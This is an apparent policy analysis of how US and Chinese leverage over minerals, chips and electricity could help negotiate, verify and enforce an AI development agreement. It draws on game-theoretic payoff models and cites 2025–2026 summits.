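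### Ways to replace a mineral

Using less of a material is usually the fastest response to a cutoff, because manufacturers only have to change a design or a process. When rare-earth prices jumped after 2010, oil refiners and magnet makers cut their use within about two years.

Recycling plants are also fairly quick to build, but they can process only what people throw away. If use of a metal grows at rate g per year and products last L years, today's scrap can cover at most 1/(1 + g)^L of today's use. With 7 percent growth and products that last ten years, the limit is 1/1.07^10, or 51 percent, even if recyclers recover all the metal.

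Producing a byproduct such as gallium requires only extra equipment at an existing plant. In January 2025 the Greek company Metlen announced a project to recover gallium at its alumina refinery and aimed for full output in 2028, so three years is a reasonable guess for how long it takes to bring new gallium production to full output.

A country can also synthesize a material if its engineers already know a workable process. Germany had a process for making ammonia in 1914, but it still needed about four years to make nearly as much nitrogen as it had bought from Chile.

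New refineries take longer when the chemistry is hard. Rare earths behave so similarly that plants pass them through hundreds of tanks of acid and solvent, each separating them only slightly. Permits can take longer than construction. *America's path to breaking off China's critical minerals chokepoint* (Lewis, 2026) puts the average American permitting time at seven to ten years. Mines take the longest. The IEA found that major mines that opened in the 2010s had taken about 16 years from discovery to first production, though developing a known deposit takes many fewer years.

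### What the United States and its partners have paid for

In December 2025 the United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel signed the Pax Silica Declaration, a promise to coordinate their supplies of minerals, energy, chips and AI infrastructure. The European Union joined on June 25, 2026 (European Commission, *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration*, 2026), and the declaration had 25 signatories by August (ITIF, 2026). Jacob Helberg, the American official who leads the effort, attributes some of this growth to China. He said its export controls had alarmed Japan and European countries (Seth, *Can the US and its allies break China’s grip on rare earths*, 2026).

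Most of the money so far is American. Lewis lists $7.5 billion that Congress gave the Pentagon for critical minerals in July 2025, and Project Vault, a stockpile with $10 billion from the US Export-Import Bank and $2 billion from private investors. In August 2026 the government announced more than $2 billion in mining projects (Mishra's *US unveils $2bn boost for domestic mining initiatives* (2026)). It also awarded $500 million to seven projects in lithium, cobalt, battery recycling and advanced materials (Gonzalez's *US awards $500m to seven critical minerals and battery projects* (2026)), and $162 million to nine projects that recover minerals (Fargher's *Critical Minerals Recovery* (2026)).

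The United States uses only about $11 million of gallium a year, less than a thousandth of Project Vault's funding. In October 2025 the US government agreed to invest in a plant in Western Australia that would recover 100 tons a year, about five times what American industry uses. Together with the 50 tons a year that Metlen plans to produce, this would raise world output by about a sixth. Buyers would still need specialists to purify the metal for wafers.

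Magnet production is further behind. MP Materials, which runs the rare-earth mine at Mountain Pass in California, plans to open a second magnet factory in 2028 and reach 10,000 tons of magnets a year. China exported 5,238 tons in March 2026, according to S&P Global's *Rare earth trade détente could undermine Western investments* (2026), so MP's yearly output would equal about two months of Chinese exports at that rate. MP is also building a unit to separate heavy rare earths, the group that China has kept scarcest. Washington has given USA Rare Earth $1.4 billion to develop a deposit in Texas.

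### Why companies don't build alone

A new refinery has to compete with Chinese plants that have already recovered their costs and can sell at prices too low for it to survive. Lewis argues that China can use its dominance to push prices down until rivals fail. Prices can also collapse unintentionally, since each new plant adds supply. Either way, private investors may lose everything, as Molycorp's did after 2011.

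A gallium price war would be cheap for both sides. World output of about 900 tons was worth roughly $520 million at the 2025 American import price of $580 a kilogram. If Chinese producers halved that price on everything they sell, they would lose about $260 million a year. A government that guaranteed the old price to a 100-ton plant would pay only $29 million a year, because it would subsidize a ninth as much metal. China could lower its cost by cutting only the export price, but supporting the new plant would still be affordable.

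The Pentagon bought a $400 million stake in MP Materials, lent it $150 million and guaranteed it at least $110 a kilogram for ten years for neodymium-praseodymium, the main rare-earth ingredient of magnets. If the market price is $70, the government pays the other $40, or $40 million for every 1,000 tons. The Pentagon also promised to find buyers for all the magnets from the company's new factory.

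### How a truce can stop replacement

China's export restrictions make new plants outside China profitable, so lifting the restrictions can make those plants fail. S&P Global reported that dysprosium oxide cost $2,000 a kilogram in North America in April 2026, ten times the Chinese price.

Suppose a new plant needs an average price of $560 to repay its investors, and the price outside China will be $2,000 if the restrictions last or $200 if they end. If q is the chance that they last, the plant is worth building when

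2,000q + 200(1 − q) > 560, or q > 20 percent.

A truce that lowered the chance of a cutoff from 30 to 10 percent would cut the expected price from $740 to $380 a kilogram, below the $560 the plant needs, and the investors would withdraw. The chance of a cutoff would have to be higher than 20 percent for them to break even, because new plants would bring down the $2,000 price. A government price guarantee of $560 would solve this problem, since the plant would earn enough whatever China did. If prices fell to $200, the guarantee would cost $18 million a year for a plant that made 50 tons.

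After the May 2026 summit, industry experts told S&P Global that easier Chinese exports could make some Western projects uneconomic and threaten billions of dollars of American public investment. Nick Trickett, an S&P analyst, thought the projects would still go ahead as long as the price floors lasted. Ashley Zumwalt-Forbes of Rice University called the summit announcement "noise" and argued for continuing to invest, because China could cut supplies again at any time. China has recently suspended its controls for only two months at a time, which probably helps the new plants by keeping buyers nervous. A convincing ten-year truce would hurt the plants.

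### How many AI chips China makes

American rules bar Taiwanese factories from making advanced AI chips for Chinese companies, and allied export controls keep the best lithography machines out of China. Huawei, the country's leading designer of AI chips, therefore relies on SMIC, a Chinese contract manufacturer. SMIC's best mass-production process fits about half as many transistors into each square millimeter as the Taiwanese process used for Nvidia's newest chips, according to Epoch AI.

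Huawei's output is hard to measure. Estimates for 2025 ranged from the US Commerce Department's 200,000 chips to Epoch AI's 800,000. In December 2025, Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations published two scenarios in *China's AI Chip Deficit* and considered the higher one very aggressive.

| Estimate | Huawei chips, 2025 | Huawei chips, 2026 | Share of Nvidia's computing power, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
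| McGuire, median | 400,000 | 1 million | Under 3% |
| McGuire, high | 800,000 | 2 million | About 4% |
| Epoch AI | 800,000 | 1.5 million | Under 4%, at most 6% |

Epoch AI's figure for 2025 matches McGuire's aggressive case, so Huawei may have made twice as many chips that year as most analysts thought. Huawei's share of computing power is small in every estimate, because Nvidia sells about four times as many chips and each does roughly seven times as much work. Epoch AI estimates Huawei's 2026 output at the equivalent of 880,000 Nvidia H100s, compared with 23 million for Nvidia.

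High-bandwidth memory now limits Huawei more than processors do. Before the American memory controls of December 2024, Chinese firms stockpiled more than ten million stacks of foreign memory, which Epoch AI expects to run out in 2026. It estimates that 430,000 of Huawei's 1.5 million chips that year use the old stock or memory smuggled in 2025, 80,000 use newly smuggled memory, and 750,000 use a slower type that China makes in large quantities. Only 240,000 use Chinese high-bandwidth memory. The stockpile gave Huawei about two years, much as Japan's oil reserves did for Japan in 1941, but this time a domestic replacement was on the way.

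China's main memory maker, CXMT, could quickly increase its output of high-bandwidth memory. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, expects it to start 100,000 wafers a month for this memory by the end of 2028, up from 5,000 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI therefore thinks Nvidia will have 11 times as much usable memory in 2028 as Huawei can get domestically, down from 73 times in 2026. But Nvidia's chips will improve faster over the same period, which offsets much of Huawei's gain. Even if China devoted 18 times as many wafers to this memory by the end of 2030, Huawei would produce only 12 to 18 percent as much computing power in 2030 as Nvidia will in 2028.

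Cambricon, another Chinese chipmaker, aims to produce about 500,000 accelerators in 2026, more than triple its 2025 output, though low yields and scarce memory may prevent it, according to Tom's Hardware's *Cambricon targets 500,000 AI chips in 2026*. If each one were as powerful as Huawei's average chip, the two companies together would reach about 5 percent of Nvidia's computing power.

CSIS's *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* cites a TrendForce projection that domestic chips will take half of China's AI chip market in 2026. This share can rise quickly without much new production because Washington and Beijing have both been keeping foreign chips out. Washington approved 879,000 chips for China. If they were all H200s, they would have about as much raw computing power as everything Huawei makes in 2026, but by the summer Beijing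 had let in only a small fraction of them. Huawei expects its AI chip revenue to rise from $7.5 billion in 2025 to about $12 billion, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue*.

### Doing more with fewer chips

Chinese laboratories also learned to train models with less compute. The best-documented case is DeepSeek, whose *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes training a strong model on 2,048 Nvidia H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia gave slower chip-to-chip links to comply with American rules. The model has 671 billion parameters but uses only about 37 billion for each piece of text, which avoids most of the calculation. DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic with eight-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones, which halves the memory they take up. It also reserved 20 of each chip's 132 processing units for managing traffic between chips, which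 made up for some of the lost link speed.

American developers can use the same methods, so these savings don't close the gap in compute. McGuire notes that DeepSeek still calls the shortage of compute its biggest constraint. According to Epoch AI, DeepSeek tried to train a later model on Huawei chips but could not complete a training run, even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia.

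Huawei tries to make up for weak chips by connecting more of them. Its current system joins 384 chips, compared with 72 in Nvidia's, and it planned a system with 8,192 for late 2026. This takes more electricity, which China has. But Huawei can't give every pair of chips in so large a system a fast connection, so the software has to keep related work on neighboring chips.

Chinese developers also publish many of their models for anyone to download. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) treats this as a response to US chip controls that goes beyond replacing the chips. Publishing models makes sense when chips are scarce, because people who download a model run it on their own hardware instead of the developer's. But the US and Chinese governments both encouraged open models before the controls tightened, so the controls can't be the only reason.

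### Do controls slow a rival or spur it?

McGuire argues that the controls are working. He says China matches or beats the United States in talent, data and electricity, so its lack of chips holds it back. Selling China three million H200s in 2026 would have supplied more computing power than it could make in any year before 2028 or 2029. He also judged that China's earlier refusal of the weaker H20 was almost certainly a bargaining tactic to get better chips. Beijing has since been offered better chips and let in few of them, which counts against that judgment.

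Analysts Sujai Shivakumar, Charles Wessner and Thomas Howell argue in the CSIS study of localization that export controls mainly spur China to replace foreign suppliers. For decades the government pressed Chinese companies to buy domestic chips and tools, but they resisted because foreign ones were better. The risk of being cut off gave them their own reason to switch. Chinese toolmakers had 10 to 15 percent of their home market before the controls tightened, 25 percent in 2024 and 35 percent in 2025.

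CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls* warns against crediting controls with investment that China had already planned. Beijing set targets for chipmaking tools in 2015, three years before Washington cut off ZTE. It gave the toolmaker Naura $1.3 billion in 2021, before the 2022 controls. China also came to dominate solar cells without controls on the equipment to make them. Controls can also hinder Chinese toolmakers by cutting off foreign parts and engineers. Research spending by eight of these toolmakers grew very fast both before and after the controls, though slightly more slowly after 2021.

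The earlier study also shows why dates alone can't settle the dispute. In 2019, after seeing what happened to ZTE, the Chinese memory maker YMTC began a campaign involving more than 800 people to remove American suppliers, although it didn't yet face any significant American controls. A company can therefore react to the fear of controls years before it faces any, and comparing the years before and after a rule would count that reaction as part of the original plan.

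#### Separating controls from the plan

To isolate the effect of controls, *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compares similar products inside and outside a 2007 American rule on goods that could help China's military. Officials had proposed to control 77 product groups but dropped 18. Chinese companies that had imported the controlled products raised their research spending by 49 percent and their patent applications by 41 percent, relative to companies that had imported only the dropped ones. The first group's domestic suppliers more than quadrupled their patent applications related to the controlled goods.

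The patent data are good evidence that controls increase effort, but weaker evidence that they produce working substitutes, because a patented invention may never become a usable product. Total imports of the controlled goods fell by 55 percent, so the companies had not found enough foreign replacements. Officials also chose which products to drop partly by whether China could buy them elsewhere, so the two groups may have differed from the start.

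Researchers disagree about whether the American Entity List, a trade blacklist, reduces or increases innovation by the Chinese companies on it. *Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms* (Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa, 2026) finds that listed companies lost 58 percent of their revenue and a third of their staff, though on average they stayed solvent. *Technological Decoupling?* (Cao, de Nicola and colleagues) finds that American sanctions reduced both the number and the quality of Chinese companies' patents, mainly because the companies lost American collaborators. But Albertson and colleagues cite four other papers that found more research or patenting after a listing.

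These findings are compatible if controls make companies spend more on research but get less from each yuan. A company that spends 49 percent more and gets a third less per yuan ends up with about the same research output as before (1.49 × 0.67 ≈ 1).

Another test is whether China does better against its own targets where the controls are tightest, as it should if they push it beyond its plans. In 2025 Chinese suppliers held 35 percent of the home market for chipmaking tools, above the goal of 30 percent, but only about 30 percent of the market for chips in general, far below the goal of 70 percent. This supports the view that controls spur China, but the 35 percent covers mostly tools for older chips, which the controls affect least. Epoch AI expects no Chinese replacement for the most advanced tools before 2030, although a laboratory in Shenzhen has reportedly built a prototype extreme-ultraviolet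 machine from parts of old Dutch ones.

If controls were the main reason China was replacing American chips, the H200 decision, which relaxed them, should have slowed the effort. Oxford Economics' *US chip exports unlikely to derail China’s local production push* (2026) predicted in February that it would not, and Beijing's import limits support that prediction. Perry World House's *U.S. Semiconductors and China’s AI Military Ambitions* argues that Beijing wants both American chips and its own chip industry. Controls have probably sped up China's replacement of ordinary chips and tools, and lifting them now would not reverse that. For advanced AI chips, controls have deprived China of far more compute than its extra effort has replaced.

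### How long the leverage lasts

Internet Governance Project (2026) observes that the debate has moved from whether chip controls can contain China to how long they can delay it. The same question applies to China's mineral controls. These rough dates assume that both sides keep spending at their present rate.

| Supply | Who can withhold it | What would replace it | When the leverage mostly fades |
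|---|---|---|---|
| Gallium | China | Stockpiles, plants in Australia and Greece | About 2028 |
| Common rare-earth magnets | China | American, Japanese and European factories | Around 2030 |
| Heavy rare earths | China | New ore, new separation plants, magnets that use less | Early 2030s |
| High-bandwidth memory | South Korea and the United States | CXMT and smaller Chinese makers | Around 2030 |
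| AI accelerators | United States and Taiwan | Huawei and other Chinese designers | After 2030 |
| Extreme-ultraviolet lithography | Netherlands | A Chinese machine | After 2030, date unknown |

If the Australian and Greek plants reach their planned 150 tons and Chinese output stays the same, China's share of new gallium will fall from 99 to 85 percent. By the formula that Clayton and colleagues use, China's power would drop by almost 60 percent.

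Leverage that is about to fade becomes more tempting to use. Suppose that keeping a threat in reserve is worth b a year to a state, because its rival behaves more cautiously, and that the threat will work for T more years. Carrying it out brings a one-time gain of U but drives the customers away for good. The state does better by carrying it out if

U > b × T.

If U is 25 and b is 10, a state with five years left (T = 5) should hold back, because 25 is less than 10 × 5 = 50. With two years left, it should act, because 25 is more than 10 × 2 = 20. A program to replace a supply shortens T, so it can provoke the cutoff it was meant to guard against.

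A supplier also gains less from a cutoff as its customers build stockpiles, so it should be most tempted to impose one when new plants are clearly on the way but not yet working and stocks are still low. For gallium and magnets, that period is roughly now until 2028. China has so far kept extending the pauses in its export restrictions, which suggests that it still values the threat of a cutoff more than an actual one. The cheapest way for American buyers to shorten that period is to build stockpiles before the new plants open.

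Washington has less reason than Beijing to hurry. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) notes that few export controls have stopped a technology from spreading in the long run. But if the US hold over accelerators lasts past 2030, it would outlast China's hold over gallium by several years. If the decisive advances in AI come before the US hold ends, Chinese chipmakers won't have caught up in time to matter. Beijing would then have more reason to restrict minerals early, although its restrictions have so far stopped car factories and not AI laboratories.

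## Can control of minerals and power help to reach and enforce an AI agreement?

While the United States and China still depend on each other, either government could use a supply it controls to get the other to negotiate limits on AI, to check that it complies, or to punish it for cheating. A supply that suits one purpose may be useless for another.

| Supply | Bring a rival to negotiate | Detect cheating | Punish cheating |
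|---|---|---|---|
| Refined minerals | Yes, until buyers replace them | Almost useless | Slow, and hurts other industries first |
| Advanced chips | Yes, but Washington already withholds the best ones from China | Good for counting, poor for showing what the chips are doing | Slow for chips a rival owns, immediate for chips it rents |
| Electricity | No, since neither side supplies the other | Good for large sites | Only by force, or by a government against its own companies |
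| Water | No | Weak supporting evidence | Only locally |

### An exchange of hostages

Two countries that need each other's supplies have a reason to keep an agreement, because each can cut the other off for breaking it. China can stop exporting gallium and rare earths, and the United States and its partners can stop exporting chips. Rulers in medieval Europe sometimes created a similar threat deliberately by exchanging sons, whom each could harm if the other broke a treaty.

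Payoffs from Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) help show what such hostages can do. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI at least as capable as the most competent humans at every kind of mental work. *Against racing to AGI* sets out to refute a view in which two states get 3 each if neither races to build AGI and 2 each if both do. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. With these payoffs, each state does better by racing, whatever its rival does.

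Suppose that a state that races alone will lose a vital supply with probability q, and that the loss would cost it L. Racing alone is now worth 4 − qL, so restraint pays better if

qL > 1.

If the loss is 3 and the chance is 50 percent, qL is 1.5 and each state does better to hold back as long as the other does. Both could still end up racing, because a state that holds back while its rival races gets 0. Hostages make restraint possible for states that trust each other a little, but they don't guarantee it.

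A program to replace the supply weakens this arrangement. If one state halves its loss to 1.5, qL falls to 0.75, and that state is tempted to race again. Its rival can foresee this and may refuse the agreement. China's hold on gallium could mostly fade by about 2028 and its hold on heavy rare earths by the early 2030s. Plan A, the AI Futures Project's proposal for an agreement between the two countries, would begin in 2029 and pause frontier development from 2035 to 2040. By then, threatening to withhold minerals would probably do little to enforce the agreement.

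The United States already keeps its best accelerators from China, so it can't threaten to withhold them. It could offer to sell them in return for restraint, but China could then use the chips to break the agreement.

### What the 2026 summits linked

Trump and Xi discussed both minerals and AI in 2026, but the published results of their three meetings don't connect the two.

After the Beijing summit in May, the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026) listed a Chinese promise to address American concerns about shortages of yttrium, scandium, neodymium and indium. The list also included 200 Boeing aircraft and at least $17 billion a year in farm goods, but it did not mention AI. S&P Global (2026) reported that Beijing's follow-up statements omitted the rare-earth promise. The two leaders also set up a Board of Trade, but it covers only "non-sensitive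 goods", which presumably excludes advanced chips and scarce minerals.

At the Washington summit in September, the US and Chinese governments agreed to hold regular talks on AI and to open a channel for reporting AI incidents. They left open which incidents would call for using the channel, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists the AI talks and the trade arrangements as separate items and doesn't mention minerals by name. The governments also extended the 2025 trade truce by two months, which put off the disputes over rare-earth supplies and technology restrictions, according to *Five key takeaways from Trump's summit with Xi Jinping in Washington* (2026).

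Before the Shenzhen meeting in November, Bessent said the AI talks would cover shared testing methods and a direct line for alerts about serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). On November 19, Trump and Xi agreed on what Trump called "minimum guardrails" for AI, though he said they "didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reported Bessent as saying they had also agreed that no major military operation should start without human involvement, and that this had "nothing to do with competition". The meeting produced no new agreement on rare earths or advanced technology, according to EconoTimes' *Trump-Xi-Putin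 Shenzhen Summit Leaves Tariffs And Chip Controls Unresolved* (2026).

No public commitment makes mineral supplies depend on how either country develops AI, though the leaders may have connected the two subjects in private. The truce may also have helped the AI talks indirectly, since two governments fighting a trade war would have found it harder to arrange three summits in a year.

Both governments have had simpler uses for their leverage than an AI agreement. Closed car plants and unsold soybeans hurt particular companies and farmers, who press for relief at once. Negotiators can also bargain over a tariff in percentage points and see the same day whether the other side has cut it. The 2025 truce covered China's mineral controls together with fentanyl ingredients and retaliation against American chipmakers, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic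 and Trade Relations* (2025). Neither government has publicly demanded that the other limit its most capable models. Bessent says American laboratories need to keep their lead as a defense against dangerous Chinese AI, and Trump said in Shenzhen that he opposes strong regulations meant to "control and suppress" the technology.

If an AI agreement were tied to the mineral truce, a quarrel about soybeans could end limits on AI. The governments now renew the truce for two months at a time. If each renewal had a 95 percent chance of success, the truce would have about a 40 percent chance (0.95^18) of surviving the 18 renewals needed over three years. Mineral promises have been hard to enforce even in trade. Six months after the White House announced the end of China's mineral licensing, it tacitly accepted in its own statements that the licensing would stay, according to Aaj TV's *White House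 gets small rare earth win*.

### What inspectors can learn from electricity and heat

A large data center is hard to hide. The November 2026 chip rule implies that about 760 of Nvidia's H200 chips draw a megawatt, so 100,000 of them need about 130 megawatts. A site of that size usually needs a grid connection, a substation and large transformers, which take more than two years on average to arrive. Inspectors could learn of the site from utility records and equipment orders long before it opened. Once it runs, satellites can photograph its cooling equipment and measure the heat it gives off.

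Metering a site's power also puts an upper bound on its computing. If a site draws P watts and its most efficient available chip needs w watts, including cooling, it can't be running more than P/w chips. This bound doesn't depend on what the owner tells inspectors, but the computing it allows rises as chips become more efficient. Hardware does about 40 percent more work per unit of electricity each year, so a site held to 130 megawatts could do 1.96 times as much computing after two years. To keep the site's possible computing constant, negotiators would have to lower the power limit by about 29 percent a year.

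Power use reveals much less about what the chips are doing. A site that answers customers' questions and one that trains a banned model can draw the same power. Training does leave some trace, because a site's demand rises and falls as thousands of chips pause together to exchange results. But grid operators dislike these swings, so data centers have a legitimate reason to smooth them out.

Other industries also use a lot of power around the clock. A large aluminum smelter draws hundreds of megawatts, though inspectors could tell it from a data center by visiting it or studying aerial photographs. A country could also spread the same 100,000 chips over twenty sites of 6.5 megawatts each, which would resemble ordinary office or factory loads. Their combined 130 megawatts would be about a hundredth of a percent of China's average demand in 2025, which was some 1,140 gigawatts, or about 10 trillion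 kilowatt-hours over the year. Inspectors therefore can't rule out a secret cluster from national electricity statistics. A site that burns its own gas wouldn't appear in the utility's records either, though its pipeline and heat could still reveal it.

Water use provides a little more evidence. At the rate calculated earlier for a one-gigawatt site, removing 130 megawatts of heat by evaporation would take up to about 4.7 million liters a day. High water use can confirm that a building produces a lot of heat, but low use doesn't rule it out, because a dry-cooled site uses almost no water.

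### Why minerals leave almost no trail

If each accelerator uses one gram of gallium, the illustrative figure given earlier, a million accelerators would need one ton. The world produces about 900 tons of new gallium a year, so the chips for a very large secret project would use about 0.1 percent of a year's output.

Nuclear inspectors accept a 1 percent measurement error at plutonium plants. The same error in measuring world gallium output would come to nine tons, enough for nine million accelerators. Even perfect records of output would not show how much gallium goes into AI chips, because it has many other uses and traders resell it through third countries. When American gallium imports more than doubled in 2025, nobody could have inferred from that increase how many AI chips American companies were about to install.

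Purchases of a material are a useful warning when buyers have few other reasons to want it. The Bitterfeld calcium was a clue to the Soviet bomb project because hardly anyone else needed so much of it. The closest equivalents in AI are finished or nearly finished products, such as stacks of high-bandwidth memory, advanced chip packages and the accelerators themselves.

### Counting chips and checking their work

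Current proposals therefore focus on chips and data centers. Under Plan A, as Gan summarizes it, each country would declare its compute, and inspectors would count chips and audit data centers. Developers could train models only in audited clusters and would open their research to the other side.

Inspectors counting AI chips would start from estimates that differ widely. Estimates of Huawei's output in 2025 ranged from 200,000 to 800,000 chips. An undeclared data center holding the 600,000 chips between those estimates would have roughly the computing power of 350,000 Nvidia H100s, based on Epoch AI's conversion for Huawei's 2026 chips. Inspectors would need factory records to narrow that range, including records from past years, because an agreement that tracked only new chips would miss the old ones. Smuggling adds to the uncertainty.

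Counting chips also doesn't show what they are being used for. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) suggests having chips occasionally save a snapshot of the model they hold. The developer would keep a record of its training, and an inspector could later check that the record accounts for the snapshots. Inspectors could catch a large banned training run by examining only a sample of the chips, but the chips would have to be secure against tampering by a government. The method also can't cover undeclared chips, so it depends on an accurate count.

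Power records and chip records are more useful together. If a declared site uses more power than its recorded chips can explain, it probably holds undeclared chips. A site that uses little power despite having many chips on record may have moved them.

Inspections can also expose some of a country's secrets. Gan cites work by Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare partly because the openness needed to prove compliance can weaken a country. An auditor could learn how a laboratory trains its models efficiently and take that knowledge home. Companies also keep their newest models private for a while. Fudenberg and Koh find that the longer capabilities stay hidden inside a company, the harder it is for rivals to sustain restraint, because a cheater can build a bigger lead before anyone responds. Meters and chip counts are slow to reveal this kind of lead, since a company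 can gain it with hardware it has already declared.

### How long is there to respond?

In 1989, American officials assessing verification of the START nuclear arms treaty distinguished between collecting information, judging whether a violation mattered, and having time to respond to it. Gan turns the question of response time into a calculation for AI.

Suppose the leader and the follower in Gan's scenario both pause capability research, and the follower secretly resumes. If it resumes at the start of the pause, it needs 12 months to catch up. Both countries keep installing chips during the pause, so a secret program that starts later has more compute and catches up faster. The response time falls to 8.6 months a year into the pause and to 5.7 months after two years, even if both countries have kept the agreement until then and the gap between their models hasn't changed.

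Gan then asks whether monitoring is worth its price. Each country gets 2.5 if both comply, 3.2 if it cheats and gets away with it, and 1.0 if they race, either because they never agreed or because one caught the other and restarted. If p is the chance that the rival finds out in time, cheating doesn't pay when

2.5 ≥ 1.0p + 3.2(1 − p), which means p ≥ 0.7/2.2 ≈ 32 percent.

If monitoring a cheater produces an average of m findings a month, the chance of at least one finding within w months is 1 − e^(−mw). The less time there is to respond, the larger m has to be. Monitoring lowers each country's payoff by 27m, and neither will accept a loss of more than 1.5, the amount it gains by complying instead of racing.

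| Months into the pause | Time to respond, in months | Cost of enough monitoring | Worth paying? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.86 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.20 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.46 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.7 | 1.80 | No |

The agreement stops being worth its cost after 18.9 months. Halving the price of monitoring extends this to 31.8 months. A one-month delay between discovering a violation and acting on it shortens it from 18.9 months to 14.8, and a two-month delay shortens it to 10.9.

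The 18.9-month figure depends on invented payoffs, so it is not a forecast. The direction of the result is more reliable because it depends only on compute growing while models do not advance. An agreement that also capped chip purchases would push that date back, which is a good reason to count chips and limit power during a pause.

A 32 percent chance of being caught is also low. It deters a government that weighs its payoffs as Gan assumes, but a government that cheated anyway would go undetected 68 percent of the time. Cutting that figure to 10 percent at the start of the pause would take about six times as much monitoring, more than either country in the example would pay for.

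### Would a mineral cut bite in time?

In Gan's game, a country that discovers cheating responds by restarting its own program. A government might prefer to cut off the cheater's supplies, because that wouldn't speed up a dangerous race. But a cutoff takes effect only after the cheater's stocks run out.

American gallium users hold nine weeks of stock. If China cut off only American buyers, and Canada, Japan and Germany kept providing their usual two thirds of American supply, that stock would last about 26 weeks by the rule for time to shortage. Parts already in production would keep arriving after that. The violator would also keep using every chip it already had, since a finished accelerator needs no more gallium.

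Gan's equations give a rough estimate of how long a cut would delay a secret program. In one example, the program begins a year into the pause and would catch up in 8.6 months without a cut. If a cut stopped all growth in its compute from the first day, the program would need about 10.4 months. If the rival took three months to discover the program and stocks lasted two more, the cut would take effect in the sixth month and delay the program by about 11 days. A real cut would delay the program less, because it wouldn't stop every new chip.

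Supply cuts matter more when cheating takes longer to give an advantage. In Gan's three-company scenario, development takes 18 months, and freezing compute at the start nearly doubles that time. But a country that first stockpiled a year's worth of gallium could cheaply remove most of the threat of a supply cut here too.

Cutting off China's access to rented chips would be the fastest peaceful punishment available to Washington, because a data center can shut out a customer the same day and the customer has no stock to fall back on. Forecasters expected China to rent a third of its advanced compute by the end of 2027. Losing that third would have a modest effect, slowing China's research by about 18 percent and lengthening its catch-up time in Gan's scenario by about a month. But the November 2026 rule imposes most of this punishment before there is any agreement to enforce, so Washington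 would have little of it left to use as a threat.

### Pause, deter, race or share

Advocates of a moratorium want governments to stop the most dangerous AI development. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit, called for a ban on superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, until it has public support and scientists broadly agree that it is safe. Roussel and colleagues cite polls in which 64 percent of Americans agreed that developers should wait for proof of safety. In some cases in their model, a pause depends on each state trusting the other, and verification and hostages could supply some of the missing trust. In others, the follower would race regardless, so the leader needs a way to stop it.

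The American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, objects that a pause by one country would "hand an enormous advantage to China." It notes that soon after the call for a ban, Alibaba's chief executive announced a plan to pursue superintelligence with more than $53 billion in investment. This is a strong objection to a pause by one country, but a weaker one to a pause that both countries verify.

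Another group would rely on force. Fudenberg and Koh note that a 2025 paper by the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks and his coauthors, and work by the AI Futures Project, describe how threatening to sabotage or destroy a rival's data centers might keep the United States and China from breaking out. Such a threat needs no treaty, and an attack, unlike a cut in mineral supplies, would affect chips that are already running. Large sites are easy to find by their power use and heat, which makes the threat more believable but also gives states a reason to scatter or bury them. That would make peaceful inspection harder. The most serious problem is that a strike on a nuclear-armed state's data centers could start a war, perhaps over a program that the attacker had misjudged. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum leave some room for carefully designed deterrence but count preventive war among the main dangers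 of a race.

Those who favor racing argue that AGI may come soon, that it would let its owner dominate everyone else, that this owner must not be a hostile state, and that the rival is racing or will. Some add that safety researchers need the strongest models, both to study and to help with their work, so slowing down would delay safety too. On this view, a country should use a chokepoint to widen its lead, and would waste it by trading it for limits on its own laboratories. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that racing makes sense only if the opponent is certain to race, and that one country's choice influences the other's. They also doubt that winning would bring complete domination. The argument for racing is strongest when nobody can check what the rival is doing, so better verification weakens it.

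*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models a bargain in which the leader shares some of its discoveries and the laggard gives up the most dangerous research. In the model, two states make progress at random, any new technology may harm both, and the first to reach a decisive kind of AI gains a large advantage. Simply paying the laggard to stay out fails. If the leader pays in installments, it stops once it is so far ahead that the laggard can't catch up, and the laggard knows this. If it pays all at once, the laggard can take the money and keep racing. Shared knowledge keeps the laggard close enough to resume the race if the leader stops sharing, so both have a reason to continue. The bargain can survive even if neither side can fully monitor the other.

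One parallel for an AI agreement is the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which offers countries help with nuclear power in return for giving up nuclear weapons. About 40 countries could build such weapons and nine have, though American protection of allies is part of the reason so few have done so. The parallel with AI is loose because the knowledge that improves a harmless model often improves a dangerous one too.

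Chips are a poor thing for the leader in AI to offer the laggard in exchange for its cooperation. The laggard could keep chips it bought and use them to race, while the leader could cut off rented compute once it no longer needed the laggard's cooperation. China's minerals could help a little, because they give China, which is behind in AI, another way to punish the United States for breaking its word. As the United States reduces its dependence on those minerals, China will have less assurance that it would keep such a bargain.

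Chip controls can make an AI agreement easier to enforce but harder to reach. In Gan's scenario, a follower with as much compute as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12, so deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. Controls that keep China short of chips therefore give Washington more time to catch a violation. But Stafford and Trager find that when the rewards of winning are high, the leader offers a deal only if the laggard is close enough to threaten it, so a wide lead gives Washington less reason to sign one.

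### Bystanders, resellers and rivals at home

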